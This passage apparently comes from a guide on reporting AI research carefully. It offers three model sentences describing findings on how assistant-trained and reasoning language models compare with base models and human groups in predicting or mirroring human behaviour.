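A sentence about post-training should therefore name the objective of the training as well as fill the four blanks. A careful reporter could publish any of these:

- "Across hundreds of psychology experiments, open language models trained to act as assistants were slightly worse than their base models at predicting the answers of individual participants."
- "In games played only once, assistant models usually came closer than base models to the average choice of human players, but in repeated games they were usually worse at predicting what each player would answer."
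- "On 160 short story puzzles, reasoning models tended to write more on the items that took a group of 120 people longer on average, so the effort they spent was partly like that of the group."
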